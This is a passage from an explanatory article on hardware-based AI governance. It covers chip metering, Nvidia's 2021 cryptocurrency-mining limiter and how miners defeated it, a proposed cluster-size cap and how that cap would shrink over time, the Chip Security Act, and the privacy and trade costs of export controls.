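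With metering, a chip would count its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips, then sign the totals so that the owner could not change them. An inspector could add up the totals for a cluster and compare them with the training run its owner had declared. GPUs already contain counters that programmers use to find bottlenecks, and cloud companies bill by the hour, but neither gives an inspector a record that the owner cannot alter. The supervising processor in flexHEG, which is still only a proposal, would provide such a record.

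Even an accurate meter is better at measuring the amount of computation than at identifying its purpose. For example, a rule might restrict training but not inference. Nearly all the TPUs used to train AlphaZero were playing practice games, which is inference, so a meter that recognized training only when weights were adjusted would have classed almost the entire project as harmless. Language-model developers now use a similar method for part of their training, in which one set of chips generates answers and another uses them to adjust the model's weights.

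Nvidia tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers could not find any. In February it released the RTX 3060 with software that recognized the calculation behind Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and halved the card's mining speed. In May Nvidia began adding the same limit to newly made versions of several faster cards, but cards already sold kept their full speed. Miners defeated the limit within about 15 months. Owners with enough money at stake will probably try to defeat any restriction on hardware they own.

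Ethereum mining should have been easy for software to detect, because it was one fixed calculation that no game needed. Nvidia also had little reason to keep restricting it, since a card used for mining brought in as much money as one used for games. A government that feared a catastrophe would spend more on security, but it would have a much harder time detecting dangerous training, because training a dangerous model and training a medical one both consist of multiplying matrices.

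### Capping the size of a cluster

Since chips are hard to tell apart by purpose, some proposals limit how many a person may own without supervision. The November rental rule does this for Chinese customers. MIRI's draft agreement would set a limit for everyone, equivalent to 16 H100s or about 253,000 TPP. Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a server, so a university department could keep two servers but would have to move a third to a monitored site. A gamer would need 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit.

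At a third of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about $10^{16}$ operations per second. They would need three years for a run of $10^{24}$ operations, the size at which the agreement bans training, but only 11 days for one of $10^{22}$, the size at which it requires approval. The cap therefore makes the banned runs impractically slow but does little about the smaller runs, which inspectors would have to find in other ways.

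To keep pace with the algorithmic progress that MIRI's researchers assume, the cap would have to fall to a third of its level each year:

| Years from now | Cap in TPP | In H100s | In RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 1 | 84,000 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 28,000 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 9,400 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A single RTX 5090 would be over the limit after

$$\frac{\log(253{,}000/6{,}700)}{\log 3} \approx 3.3 \text{ years,}$$

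and by the fourth year so would an RTX 5080, which is now exempt from export controls. Governments would then have to register gaming PCs or take them away. MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research are meant to put off that point. If they doubled the time that each threefold improvement took, the cap would reach the RTX 5090 after about six and a half years. It might take longer still, since some improvements save less computation on small machines than on large ones. But gaming cards will also get faster in that time, which brings the date forward.

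A cap also requires governments to know who has the existing chips. The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported after the act takes effect. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would still leave out chips exported earlier and those that never left the United States.

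### What the controls cost

After Belle's seizure, Bell Labs faced a month's delay and paid a small fine. Today's rules affect many more people who have done nothing dangerous. A data centre in an allied country has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to share the results of these checks, its supplier must assume a forbidden use. In the five newly restricted countries, American-owned buyers need no licence if the exporter reports the shipments, but local companies need one for the same chips. That gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers, and a country that buys its chips elsewhere also escapes American monitoring.

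Supporters answer that the present rules are failing. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Smuggling on that scale takes sales from companies that obey the law. It also suggests that paper declarations alone are too weak, though the charges do not show how much smuggling a location check would have prevented.

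How much a mechanism intrudes on privacy depends on what it reports. A check that places a data-centre GPU within 20 miles reveals little about anyone. Fleet Intelligence also sends other information to Nvidia, which competes with some of its customers in renting out computing power. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so operators can check what it collects. Metering is more intrusive, because a detailed record of a chip's work could reveal what a company is building. FlexHEG is meant to avoid such disclosure, but nobody has shown it working on a large cluster. An operating licence for home computers would affect far more people, and would let its issuer switch off a critic's machine.

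Advocates of built-in limits hope the limits will allow sales to more foreign buyers, but the bills before Congress do not yet allow wider sales in return. The same defence act would add location checks through the Chip Security Act and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China through the AI Overwatch Act, even if the chips can report their location.
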